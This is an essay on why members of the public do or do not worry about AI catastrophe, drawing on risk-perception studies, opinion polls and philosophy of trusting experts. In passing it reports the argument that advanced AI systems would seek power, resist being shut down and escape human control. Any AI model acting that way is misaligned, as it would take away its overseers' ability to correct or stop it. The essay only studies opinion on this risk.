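Unlike a wish, a reasoned expectation depends on something that could turn out otherwise. An optimist who thinks that researchers will learn to control advanced AI should be able to say roughly how, by when, and what would change her mind, such as a series of systems that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards. She should also hold good news to the same standard of evidence as bad news. The same goes for a worrier, who should be able to name a result that would reassure him.

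Consistency is easier for an outsider to check. Some people expect AI to cure most cancers within ten years but dismiss the danger because AI is only a program that predicts the next word. These views are compatible, since a system might be brilliant at biology but unable to act on its own. But someone who has never thought of that explanation, and who believes in powerful AI only when discussing medicine, is probably engaging in wishful thinking.

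## Trust in specialists and the sense of danger

Someone who assumes that others will sort out the dangers of AI is relying on strangers. Researchers who study risk perception call this social trust. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) define it in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, medicine and other matters of public safety.

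When people don't know enough to judge a danger themselves, they rely on social trust, meaning their trust in the people who manage it. An air passenger can't inspect the engines, but she can judge the airline, perhaps by its safety record or by how it behaved after an accident. If she thinks well of it, she feels safe. People may treat AI the same way. A man who couldn't follow a technical paper on controlling AI can still watch an interview with the head of an AI company and decide whether she seems careful.

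Social trust and deference can have opposite effects when AI researchers fear a catastrophe. A person who defers to the researchers should fear one too, but a person who trusts them to manage the danger may hear their warning and conclude that the problem is being handled.

Trust in developers can both raise and lower a person's estimate of the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ann believes the developers' warnings and thinks there is a 40% chance that an advanced AI will try to escape human control. But she also trusts them to stop it, and gives them only a 10% chance of failing. She therefore puts the chance of losing control at 4% (0.4 × 0.1). If a scandal destroyed her trust in the developers and she raised their chance of failure to 50%, her estimate would rise to 20%, even though she still put the chance of an escape attempt at 40%.

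Ben distrusts the developers and gives them an 80% chance of failing. But he thinks their warnings are advertising, so he sees only a 5% chance that an AI will try to escape. Multiplying the two gives 4%, the same as Ann's estimate. A survey of people like Ann and Ben would find no link between trust and perceived danger, even though trust shaped both answers.

### How strongly trust affects perceived risk

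The best-known evidence that people use trust in place of knowledge comes from *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000). In the study, 91 people rated how risky and how beneficial 25 technologies and activities were, how much they knew about each one, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge of it. Trust in the authorities correlated strongly with seeing less risk and more benefit in hazards that participants knew little about, but made no significant difference for hazards they knew well.

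Siegrist and Cvetkovich's results also bear on the affect heuristic, because the usual link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk weakened when the researchers adjusted for trust. Some people may therefore call nuclear power both useful and safe because they trust the people who run the power stations. But liking nuclear power could also lead people to trust those who run it.

A much larger study casts doubt on what these results imply about AI, which is that trust should matter a great deal because most people know little about the subject. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, put the same questions to 1,070 people, 446 of them Americans recruited online and the rest students in Germany and the Netherlands. Participants rated 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, and the researchers registered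 their main analysis in advance.

People again saw less risk where they had more confidence in the authorities, but the link was weak. When confidence was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), perceived risk was only 0.16 standard deviations lower. The link was also slightly stronger when people felt they knew a lot about a hazard (0.18) than when they felt they knew little (0.15), the opposite of what Siegrist and Cvetkovich found. A difference of 0.03 hardly matters, but with over 35,000 ratings, Pauer and colleagues should easily have detected a pattern as strong as the original one if it existed.

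The result from 2000 may have been a fluke, since the sample was small. Pauer and colleagues also suggest that people may have changed. In 2000 someone who knew nothing about pesticides had little choice but to trust the authorities, whereas now they can look pesticides up and form their own opinion, though it may be a bad one. Other studies have had mixed results. One researcher found the original pattern in people's support for policies on student loans and pollution, but Pauer and two colleagues had failed to find it in three earlier studies on COVID-19, meat and climate change. So AI being hard to understand is not, by itself, a good reason to think that trust determines how dangerous people find it.

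AI was not one of the 33 hazards, but two of them resemble it in some ways. An asteroid impact, like an AI takeover, is a remote catastrophe that nobody alive has experienced. The original pattern did appear for asteroid impacts, with trust mattering more to people who felt they knew little, but with so many hazards, a few would probably fit the pattern by chance. Social media, like AI, is a fast-moving product of large technology companies. Participants rated their confidence in the authorities regulating it at 2.77 out of 7, lower than for anything else except lobbying and climate change. If they had felt the same about AI, few of them would have had much trust to reassure them.

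Pauer and colleagues also found that trust had a slightly closer link with perceived risk when people felt they had less control over a hazard than they would like, but only for hazards they often encountered in their own lives. AI seems to meet the first condition, since ordinary people can do very little about it, but not the second, since nobody has encountered an AI that is trying to take over. The researchers had not specified this analysis properly in advance, so they treat the result as a suggestion for further research.

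Trust explains only a small part of why some people see more danger in the world than others. Across all 33 hazards, the correlation between a person's average trust and average perceived risk was −0.22. Trust could therefore account for about 5% of the differences in perceived risk, which is the square of the correlation.

The link also varies by subject. Pooled studies of new technologies, and of nuclear power in particular, show that people with more trust see less risk. For COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic, the link was inconsistent and close to zero on average, as you would expect if many people were like Ann and Ben. Those who trusted the health authorities had more faith in them to cope, but were also more likely to believe their warnings that the virus was dangerous. Pauer and colleagues also note that trust in authorities sometimes goes with higher perceived risk, because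 people take their warnings seriously.

Even a strong link between trust and the sense of danger would not show what causes it. In a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concluded that the importance of trust depends on the hazard and the people asked, and that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes. Fear can reduce trust as well as result from a lack of it. A woman who is terrified of AI will probably find it hard to think well of the people building it, even if her fear came from a film.

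### Feeling ignorant and looking away

Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed a more detailed account of how trust could keep people calm, and tested it mostly with experiments. In their account, people who find an important issue too complicated feel unable to do anything about it, and so feel dependent on the government. It is unpleasant to depend on a government they think is incompetent, so they come to trust it more. They then avoid news about the issue, because it might spoil the comforting belief that somebody has it under control. Because they never learn more about the issue, they continue to feel ignorant.

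This resembles wishful thinking, since the person trusts the government partly because doing so is comforting. But the belief he wants to hold is about the government, and he may have no opinion on how large the danger is.

In three experiments, Shepherd and Kay gave people either a simple or a complex description of an energy source or the economy, then compared their answers. The complex descriptions contained more jargon or came from an economics textbook. The table gives the average results.

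| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Simple text | Complex text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, new kinds of fusion power | 48 | Trust in the government to manage them (1 to 9) | 5.39 | 6.31 |
| 2, biofuel | 46 | Seeing the public as dependent on the government (1 to 9) | 4.28 | 5.13 |
| 2, biofuel | 46 | Trust in the government to manage it (1 to 9) | 4.53 | 5.37 |
| 5, the economy | 58 | Things people could do to get through the recession, out of 18 | 7.23 | 5.07 |
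| 5, the economy | 58 | Dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 |
| 5, the economy | 58 | Trust in the government to manage it (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 |
| 5, the economy | 58 | Wish to avoid hearing about it (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 |

Readers of the complex texts were more confident that the government could manage what they had read about. This is surprising, because learning that something is very complicated should, other things being equal, make you less confident that the government can manage it. In the biofuel experiment, these readers were also more willing to let politicians rather than scientists have the final say on energy.

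In their third study, which dealt with urgency, Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how hard they found it to understand the management of oil and other resources. They then told some that the country had 40 years of oil left and others that it had 240. Among those told 40 years, people who found the subject complicated were more likely to say they would rather not know how bad things were. Among those told 240, finding the subject complicated made no clear difference. People therefore seemed to avoid learning about the problem when it was close enough to frighten them.

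The fourth study, in early 2011, asked 197 Americans which articles about the economy they would like to read. Among people who said the recession had affected them, those who had read the complex description were less interested in articles with gloomy or neutral titles, but just as interested in articles with cheerful ones. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that a page of textbook prose had put them off economics, because they would then have avoided the cheerful articles too. But people whom the recession had hardly affected became more interested in the gloomy articles after reading the complex description, which the theory doesn't explain.

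Overall, the evidence is thin. Even if complex wording increases trust as much as it did in the first experiment, a study with 48 people would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect. Several results barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some small experiments should fail to find an effect even when it is real, so a series with no failures is a reason for caution.

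The order in which dependence, trust and avoidance arise is also uncertain. People may first want to avoid a subject and then tell themselves that the government is dealing with it. Shepherd and Kay randomly assigned people to read a simple or a complex text, but they only measured dependence, trust and avoidance afterwards. In the last experiment they tested two other orders, and both fitted the answers worse than their own, but with 58 participants this is weak support.

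The same two researchers, Shepherd and Kay (2014), later reported supporting results in *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters*. They studied the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and found that people were less inclined to learn about these events when they saw the government as competent and able to act. No other team appears to have published a replication of the whole chain. In the closest study, Hoogeveen and colleagues tried to strengthen people's belief in a controlling God by making them feel out of control, and failed. That experiment tested a related theory, but trust in a government might respond differently from belief in God.

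None of these studies included AI, but the same chain might apply to it. For example, a woman might listen to a podcast about AI safety, get lost after ten minutes, and feel that only the government could do anything about the problem. She might then decide that the government must have people working on it, and skip the next episode.

If this is common, people who say they know little about AI should be calmer than people who say they know a lot. Travis M.'s survey for Clearer Thinking found no detectable relationship between how much people said they knew and how concerned they were. People who found the subject bewildering should also have avoided it more as warnings about AI became more alarming in September 2026. One researcher's warning drew over 110 million views that month, but nobody knows how many people avoided the subject.

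Feeling ignorant may lead to deference as well as to social trust. One article states its finding in its title, *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*. But the article also says that people often fail to give experts more weight than laypeople, even though they should. If the same is true of AI, ignorance alone won't make people defer to specialists, and they may listen to a relative instead.

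### AI scientists and AI systems

To find out whether trust keeps people calm about AI, researchers have to specify whom or what people trust. A person can think that AI researchers are honest, their employers greedy, the government useless and the chatbot on her phone reliable. These opinions could affect her sense of danger differently.

American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general in a 2025 study by Dror Walter and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes the study, which asked a national sample to judge scientists' credibility, prudence and freedom from bias, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work is beneficial. The main reason for the negative view was doubt about AI scientists' prudence, because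 respondents thought AI science was having unintended consequences.

Doubts about specialists' prudence should reduce social trust in them more than deference to them. You can believe what a reckless chemist tells you about explosives and still not want him to store them next door. Similarly, an American might accept an AI researcher's opinion on what the next system will be able to do, but doubt that the researcher will be careful with it. Someone who holds both views has little reason to be calm, because she believes the warnings but doesn't expect the people who issue them to prevent the disaster.

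However, people could trust AI scientists less than climate scientists and still trust them a fair amount. The researchers also did not set out to test whether people with a higher opinion of AI scientists worry less about extinction.

The public's opinion of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI. Walter and colleagues had considered whether the negative views arose because AI was new and unfamiliar, but this result suggests that familiarity alone won't remove them. Views of AI scientists were also less divided by party than views of climate science or science in general. So if Republicans were calmer about AI than Democrats in some 2026 polls, the reason is probably not a long-standing difference in how the parties see AI scientists.

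In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) used a large survey of American adults to look for factors associated with concern about AI. They name general trust in science as one of the key factors, along with experience of using chatbots such as ChatGPT, gender, and whether people prefer precaution or unrestricted innovation. Trust in science could plausibly raise or lower concern. One person who trusts science may expect it to produce safe machines, while another may take warnings about AI seriously because scientists have signed them. If a population contained both, a single correlation would show only which was more common.

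*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) looks at trust and perceived AI risk together, but it concerns trust in machines rather than in people. It uses face-to-face interviews conducted in China in the winter of 2024 to 2025, with 10,294 valid responses from 31 provinces and regions. The researchers measured people's general readiness to trust automated technology, and their beliefs that it is competent, has good intentions and acts with integrity. People also rated the benefits of AI and its risks, including job losses, loss of privacy and biased decisions.

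All four aspects of trust were associated with seeing more benefit in AI, but their links to perceived risk differed. People who were more willing to trust automated systems in general saw slightly more risk. People who believed that the systems had good intentions saw less risk, and this link was about three times as strong. Beliefs about competence and integrity were not significantly associated with perceived risk in the main analysis.

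The researchers call the combination of trust and awareness of risk "vigilant trust". In their explanation, people who are open to AI pay more attention to it and so notice its faults as well as its advantages. For example, someone who relies on a navigation system every day has more chances to see it send her down a closed road. In line with this, people who knew more about AI tended to see both more benefits and more risks.

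Only the finding about good intentions linked trust in machines to less perceived danger, and it may be partly circular. Someone who thinks that AI systems mean well has more or less already decided that they are harmless. The survey can't show that people first came to trust AI and then stopped fearing it.

The main analysis also left out respondents who answered "do not know" to key questions, such as whether various uses of AI were acceptable to them. This removed more than a third of the valid responses, leaving 6,617 respondents. If people do rely on trust when they know little, the analysis probably excluded many of those who do so. And since the risks on the list were everyday ones, the results may not apply to extinction.

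### Companies and governments

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. From May 13 to 15, 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances or to simplify people's tasks.

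Many people must have chosen both selfish and generous motives, since majorities chose each of the four. They could think a company is greedy and still expect it to avoid a disaster, if only because a disaster would be bad for business. Similarly, airline passengers can feel safe without believing that the airline cares about them. But someone who thinks a company mainly wants power has less reason to expect it to give up an advantage for safety.

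People also have doubts about the government. Two-thirds of respondents in the CBS poll thought US government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Majorities held this view in every age group and at every level of education. If feeling ignorant about AI increased people's trust in the government as much as Shepherd and Kay's theory suggests, you might expect less educated people to trust it more, and many of them to be satisfied with its policy. But education is only a rough guide to who feels ignorant about AI. Feeling ignorant may also raise trust in the government, but from a very low level.

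The CBS poll contains some direct evidence of a link between social trust and perceived harm from AI. People who doubted the government were especially likely to think that AI would reduce the number of jobs. This fits the theory that people judge a danger by how much they trust those who manage it, but it also fits the reverse explanation, that people who expect to lose their jobs blame the government for not protecting them.

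Majorities of Democrats and independents doubted that the government's policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, whereas Republicans were generally divided. In ABC's poll that autumn, Republicans were also less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction. Republicans may be calmer because they have more faith in the people in charge, who in 2026 belong to their own party. They may also be following President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI.

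A change of president could help separate these explanations. If trust in the government is what matters, Republicans should become more worried and Democrats less worried when a Democrat takes office, even if politicians on each side keep saying the same things about AI.

Low public trust isn't always a mistake, though commentators often treat it as a fault to repair. Bearth and Siegrist (2021) question that view in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, partly by looking at how the Fukushima nuclear accident affected public trust. A person who trusts a careless manager is calm for a bad reason. Whether people should trust AI specialists depends on how well those specialists judge and manage the danger.

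### Countries with more trust

If social trust keeps people calm, people should worry less about AI in countries where trust in the authorities is higher. China is a useful case because, according to *Beyond Risk Reduction*, public trust in the authorities is relatively high there and the government leads AI regulation.

On a scale from 1 to 7, Chinese respondents rated the risks of AI at 4.50 on average and the benefits at 4.97. The risk rating is above the midpoint of 4, so people in a country with fairly high trust still see considerable risk in AI. These ratings can't show whether the Chinese are calmer than Americans, because Americans have not answered the same questions. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticise a technology that the government promotes, since the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, conducted the survey.

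In the Chinese data, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it, the opposite of what you would expect. Trust in the government might explain this. The researchers suggest that people who feel protected by regulation may be ready to accept risks they know about. If so, trust in the government would reduce the effect of a perceived danger on people's behaviour without making the danger seem smaller, which would help to explain why some people accept that AI is dangerous and carry on as usual.

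This explanation remains a guess, because the analysis did not include how much each person trusted the government. Another explanation might be that people who know more about AI both see more risks and are keener to use it. The researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, but they measured it with only four questions, so some of the difference in knowledge probably remained. The odd result also disappeared when they looked only at the AI products that people had heard of least.

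### How much calm trust could explain

The American figures rule out trust in company leaders as a general explanation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of adults must therefore belong to both groups, which is nearly two-thirds of those who were concerned. If these people seldom think about the danger, it isn't because they trust company leaders.

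The unconcerned are harder to judge. They made up 25% of adults, and 26% of adults did not say that they had little or no trust in company leaders. Based on these totals, nearly all of the unconcerned could have trusted the leaders, but only about a quarter would have if trust were unrelated to concern. Quinnipiac could settle the question by reporting trust in company leaders separately for the unconcerned and for everyone else. Without that breakdown, low trust in the country as a whole is weak evidence about the unconcerned.

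Distrust could even keep some people calm. When the head of an AI company says that his product might end the world, a listener who thinks he only wants power and money may dismiss the warning as a sales pitch. That listener would worry more if he trusted the company more. Most Americans can't be reacting this way, since most are both distrustful and concerned, but the reaction may be common among the few who aren't concerned at all. A pollster who assumed that trust always calms people would misunderstand this group.

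People may also trust groups that the polls don't ask about, such as safety inspectors, the army, university researchers or engineers inside the companies who would refuse to do anything insane. An employee can despise his managing director but completely trust the woman who maintains the lifts. Doubts about government policy don't rule out this sort of trust either, because "used in appropriate ways" covers everything from cheating at school to surveillance. Someone may expect the government to fail at most of that but still expect it to stop a machine from killing everyone.

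No published survey seems to have asked people directly whether they are calm about extinction because they think specialists have the risk under control. Pauer and colleagues asked about this kind of trust, but not about AI. Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists, but were comparing them with other scientists. The Chinese researchers asked about machines, and CBS asked about policy. In Moss and Sleegers's study, a few people who rejected the warning about extinction said AI would stay under control because people would regulate it, but the researchers had asked only a general question about their reasons.

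A better survey would ask separately how likely an advanced AI is to become dangerous and how likely somebody is to stop it if it does. Trust in those who manage the danger should mainly affect the answers to the second question. The survey would also need to ask whom people expect to stop it. Someone with the belief PauseAI describes, that clever people are in charge, might be unable to name any of them. Polls about trust in companies, scientists or the government would not detect this belief, and a scandal at one AI company would not necessarily weaken it.

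## When it is reasonable to defer to experts

Leaving AI to the specialists may be sensible. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed some things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could have investigated any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime. He argued that a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for believing it, even if she couldn't judge or understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

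Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on thinking for herself about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson may raise objections, but Hardwig thought she must let the experts decide whether her objections are any good. A man who thinks we could simply unplug a dangerous AI should therefore defer to researchers if they tell him it wouldn't be that easy, even if the idea still seems good to him. A woman who fears that her chatbot is plotting against her should also defer if researchers tell her it isn't.

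Hardwig's argument has limits that matter for AI. He counted people as experts because they had carried out long and systematic inquiry, and he expected their views to be more accurate than a layperson's where such inquiry is necessary and helps to settle the question. Inquiry of this kind plainly helps with questions about bridges, but it is much less clear that twenty years of work on neural networks helps anyone predict a catastrophe that has never happened. Hardwig also accepted that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. When even the best experts disagree, he thought a layperson should suspend judgment or admit to choosing a side without a rational basis.

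### Authorities and advisers

Some philosophers want laypeople to defer more completely. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that if I judge someone more likely than me to be right about a question, her testimony should replace my own reasons on that question rather than be weighed alongside them. I can still use those reasons for other purposes. For example, a woman who accepts a researcher as an authority on extinction risk shouldn't adjust the researcher's estimate because she has noticed that her chatbot is bad at arithmetic, but she can still decide not to let the chatbot do her tax return. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in which Zagzebski developed this view, explains that even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense. If it reads 39 degrees, I don't average that with my own guess.

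The main argument for complete deference, which Zagzebski took from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if an expert is right more often than you are, you rely on worse judgment whenever you overrule her. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

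In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) argues that this is a bad way to treat experts. One of her objections is that members of a closed group could use Zagzebski's test to justify believing whatever the group believes, since the group has shaped the judgment they use to apply the test. That could happen in an AI company where everyone is relaxed about advanced AI, and equally in a circle of friends who all expect it to end the world.

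Lackey also asks what a layperson should do when an authority makes an outrageous claim. Zagzebski answers that you could stop regarding your doctor as an authority if she told you to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that you can only recognise the advice as crazy by comparing it with what you already know, which complete deference doesn't allow. A layperson who follows an expert except when he knows she is wrong would also do better than one who always follows her.

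Lackey's most important objection for AI is that two authorities may contradict each other. You can't replace your own reasons with both opinions, and if you choose the better-supported one, you are weighing evidence again. She concludes that we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to consider alongside everything else, as jurors do when each side calls its own expert witness. Hexsel has since defended a narrower form of deference against some of her objections. On this view, a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. But this still requires an authority to defer to, and when distinguished AI researchers contradict each other about extinction, a layperson has little choice but to treat them as advisers.

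An adviser must be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer based only on what a competent colleague told her in passing. Matilda may know it's true, but she hasn't seen the scans and can't explain the diagnosis, so she shouldn't simply assert it as his specialist. An AI professor who says there is no danger only because colleagues he respects say so is in the same position.

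Lackey thinks that when experts disagree, we can at least tell which of them explain things clearly and listen to our concerns. These qualities help a layperson learn, but they're a weak guide to who is right. Patient and lucid people can be wrong about AI, and Lackey still counts reliability as part of being a good adviser.

### What an expert's reassurance is worth

If an expert's opinion is evidence, we can calculate how far it should move someone. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. When an expert says something, he should update his odds with this formula:

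new odds of danger = old odds × (chance she says it if AI is dangerous ÷ chance she says it if AI is safe)

A careful expert might say "no danger" in 90% of the cases where AI was safe and 20% of the cases where it was dangerous. If she says it, his odds of danger fall to 1 to 18, or about 5%. A complacent expert might say it in 90% of the safe cases but 60% of the dangerous ones, so her reassurance lowers his odds only to 1 to 6, or about 14%. The table adds an alarmist, who often sees danger where there isn't any. All the figures are invented.

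| Expert | Statement | How often she says it if AI is safe | How often she says it if AI is dangerous | His new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | "No danger" | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Careful | "Danger" | 10% | 80% | 67% |
| Complacent | "No danger" | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Complacent | "Danger" | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Alarmist | "No danger" | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| Alarmist | "Danger" | 60% | 80% | 25% |

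The careful and complacent experts behave identically when AI is safe and differ only in how often they miss a real danger, so someone who has only heard them be calm about harmless technologies can't tell them apart. An expert is most informative when she says something unexpected. A warning from the complacent expert raises the listener's estimate of the danger to 50%, compared with 25% after a warning from the alarmist. Reassurance from the alarmist is slightly stronger evidence than reassurance from the complacent expert.

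An expert's statement is no evidence about whether AI is safe if she would be equally likely to make it either way. This was true of the engineer whose bonus depended on calling his system safe, and a career can have the same effect as a bonus. A young researcher who wants a permanent job may keep quiet about the risk of extinction if his senior colleagues think the subject is silly, while one who works for an organisation that exists to prevent extinction may keep quiet about his doubts that the risk is real.

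An expert's opinion can be uninformative because of ignorance, even without any bad motive. A brilliant engineer who has never looked into whether advanced AI would resist human control will probably give her friends' usual answer, whether or not it is true. Her brilliance makes the answer more persuasive but no more informative.

Nobody knows how often real AI experts would miss a coming catastrophe, so the percentages can't come from data. But anyone who feels reassured by an expert is in effect assuming that the expert would probably have said something else if the danger were real.

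### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He didn't claim that a novice would always have enough of this evidence to decide.

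A novice can seldom judge a technical argument directly, because he can't tell whether its premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But he may notice that one expert answers all of her opponent's objections while the opponent doesn't answer hers. Goldman thought this was some evidence of greater expertise, though he warned that a polished debater can look better informed than she is.

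Outsiders may learn more from weighing the arguments themselves about AI than about most technical subjects, because many of the arguments are in plain language. One argument for worry is that people drove other species to extinction by outcompeting them for resources, and that more capable machines could do the same to us. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* accepts that a superintelligent rogue AI could cause extinction but calls it unlikely, and examines the ways it might happen. A patient reader can follow both arguments and see whether either side answers the other. But the dispute partly depends on technical questions, such as what goals a system acquires in training, and an outsider can't settle those by noticing who sounds better prepared.

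Agreement among experts is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, learning that a thousand followers agree gives you no more evidence. More generally, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong.

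In the worked example, one careful expert's reassurance lowered the man's estimate from 20% to 5.3%. A second careful expert who reached the same conclusion independently would lower it to about 1%. If she only repeated what the first expert said, it would stay at 5.3%. If she checked the first expert's work but had trained in the same laboratory and shared some of his blind spots, she might agree with him 95% of the time when AI is safe and 70% of the time when it's dangerous. Her agreement would then lower the estimate from 5.3% to 3.9%.

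AI researchers' opinions are probably not very independent of one another. They read the same papers, go to the same conferences and move between the same few companies. Many of those who fear extinction also took their arguments from the same handful of writers. A long list of signatures is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests, whichever side collects it. Goldman thought that a smaller group could deserve more trust than a larger one if its members were more reliable and more independent. He would not side with creationists, for example, just because they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

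Credentials show a novice that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can explain how a language model works. It's much weaker evidence that she can predict whether a future system would escape control, because universities don't examine people on that, and the field has no agreed answer to test them against. A field can also have plenty of credentials and little expertise. Goldman cites as an example the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions.

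Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman describes a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Drug companies may have picked better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a novice who knows nothing else about two conflicting studies has good reason to prefer the one that wasn't funded by a drug company.

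In debates about AI, experts' interests often give reason to doubt both sides. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to call its products safe, while a safety researcher may lose his funding if people stop being afraid. Goldman worried most about biases that affect a whole field, because a novice who consults more of its members will hear the same bias from each of them. An expert's interests are most informative when she speaks against them, for instance by giving up valuable shares to issue a warning.

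Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check the prediction. Novices can therefore recognise an expert if she keeps making correct predictions that they couldn't have made themselves but can later check. They can also give some credit to people she has trained or recommends.

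Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes, so the best substitute is a record on related questions. If someone predicted years ago what AI systems would be able to do by now, or which safety measures would fail, and was right more often than her rivals, she deserves more trust about the next few years of AI development. But she could be excellent at predicting how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

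### Would the experts be alarmed?

Someone who has never compared experts may still find their apparent calm reassuring, thinking that the people who understand AI would be alarmed if the danger were serious. In a New Scientist column, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, David Krueger (2023) recalled once thinking something like this. Before 2012, Krueger, who later became an AI researcher, already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction.

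After ten years in the field, Krueger came to believe that AI researchers' main reasons for not worrying were cultural and historical. AI had been through several cycles of excitement and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They were working on narrower tasks, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers quickly dismissed them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction. In his experience, though, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

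This is only Krueger's impression, and because he has become worried himself, he may be too ready to think that his colleagues' calm is unfounded. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* gives a similar account, saying that you would expect today's great minds to be thinking hard about superintelligent AI, but that much effort has gone into denial instead. Its author is plainly worried too. Neither article shows that the calm researchers were wrong, but if Krueger is right that many of them didn't know the arguments, their calm was poor evidence that AI was safe.

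A layperson who infers from experts' silence that AI is safe relies on a chain of assumptions. He assumes that if AI were dangerous, experts would have studied the question, recognised the danger and been willing to say so in public, and that their warning would have reached him. Suppose each of these four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that he hears a warning about a real danger is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so he would hear nothing 59% of the time. Suppose also that he would hear nothing 95% of the time if AI were safe, and that he initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. Silence should then lower his estimate only modestly, to about 13%, even though each step is fairly likely.

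Warnings sometimes fail to reach people. The physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers warned in 2014 that superintelligent systems might escape human control, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Someone who missed that warning could have kept believing for years that no serious scientist was worried.

Experts can also stay silent because other experts are silent. Suppose a hundred researchers each privately think that a catastrophe is fairly likely, but each would say so only after at least five others had. None of them speaks, and each may begin to suspect that she has misunderstood something, because her 99 colleagues seem calm. An outsider sees a hundred calm experts and feels reassured, although they seem calm only because each is waiting for others to speak first.

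A very small change can break such a silence. If four of the hundred researchers were willing to speak without waiting for anyone, the other 96 would still say nothing, but if five were, the other 95 would join them. The public would then hear a hundred warnings instead of four, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. A sudden increase in warnings can therefore mislead people about how much the evidence has changed, just as the silence misled them about what researchers thought.

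A joint statement lets researchers speak out without any of them having to go first. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people, many of them AI experts, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Since then, nobody who follows the news can reasonably cite experts' silence as evidence that AI is safe.

It doesn't follow that most experts are alarmed. The day after the statement appeared, VentureBeat quoted Sara Hooker, the head of the research non-profit Cohere for AI, complaining that public discussion treated extinction risk as if it were the dominant view of the technology. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey, which also suggests that AI researchers are not generally concerned about extinction risk. People who judge expert opinion by which experts appear in the news may now overestimate how worried experts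 are, though they may once have underestimated it.

A newer version of the argument is that if AI developers believed their own warnings, they would stop building advanced AI. This is also weak, because people take risks they believe are real. Krueger suggests that many people might use a system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. Other developers may think a less careful company will build advanced AI if they don't. Developers' behaviour is some evidence that they don't consider disaster certain, but we can't tell from it whether they put the chance at 1% or 20%.

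### Who the experts are

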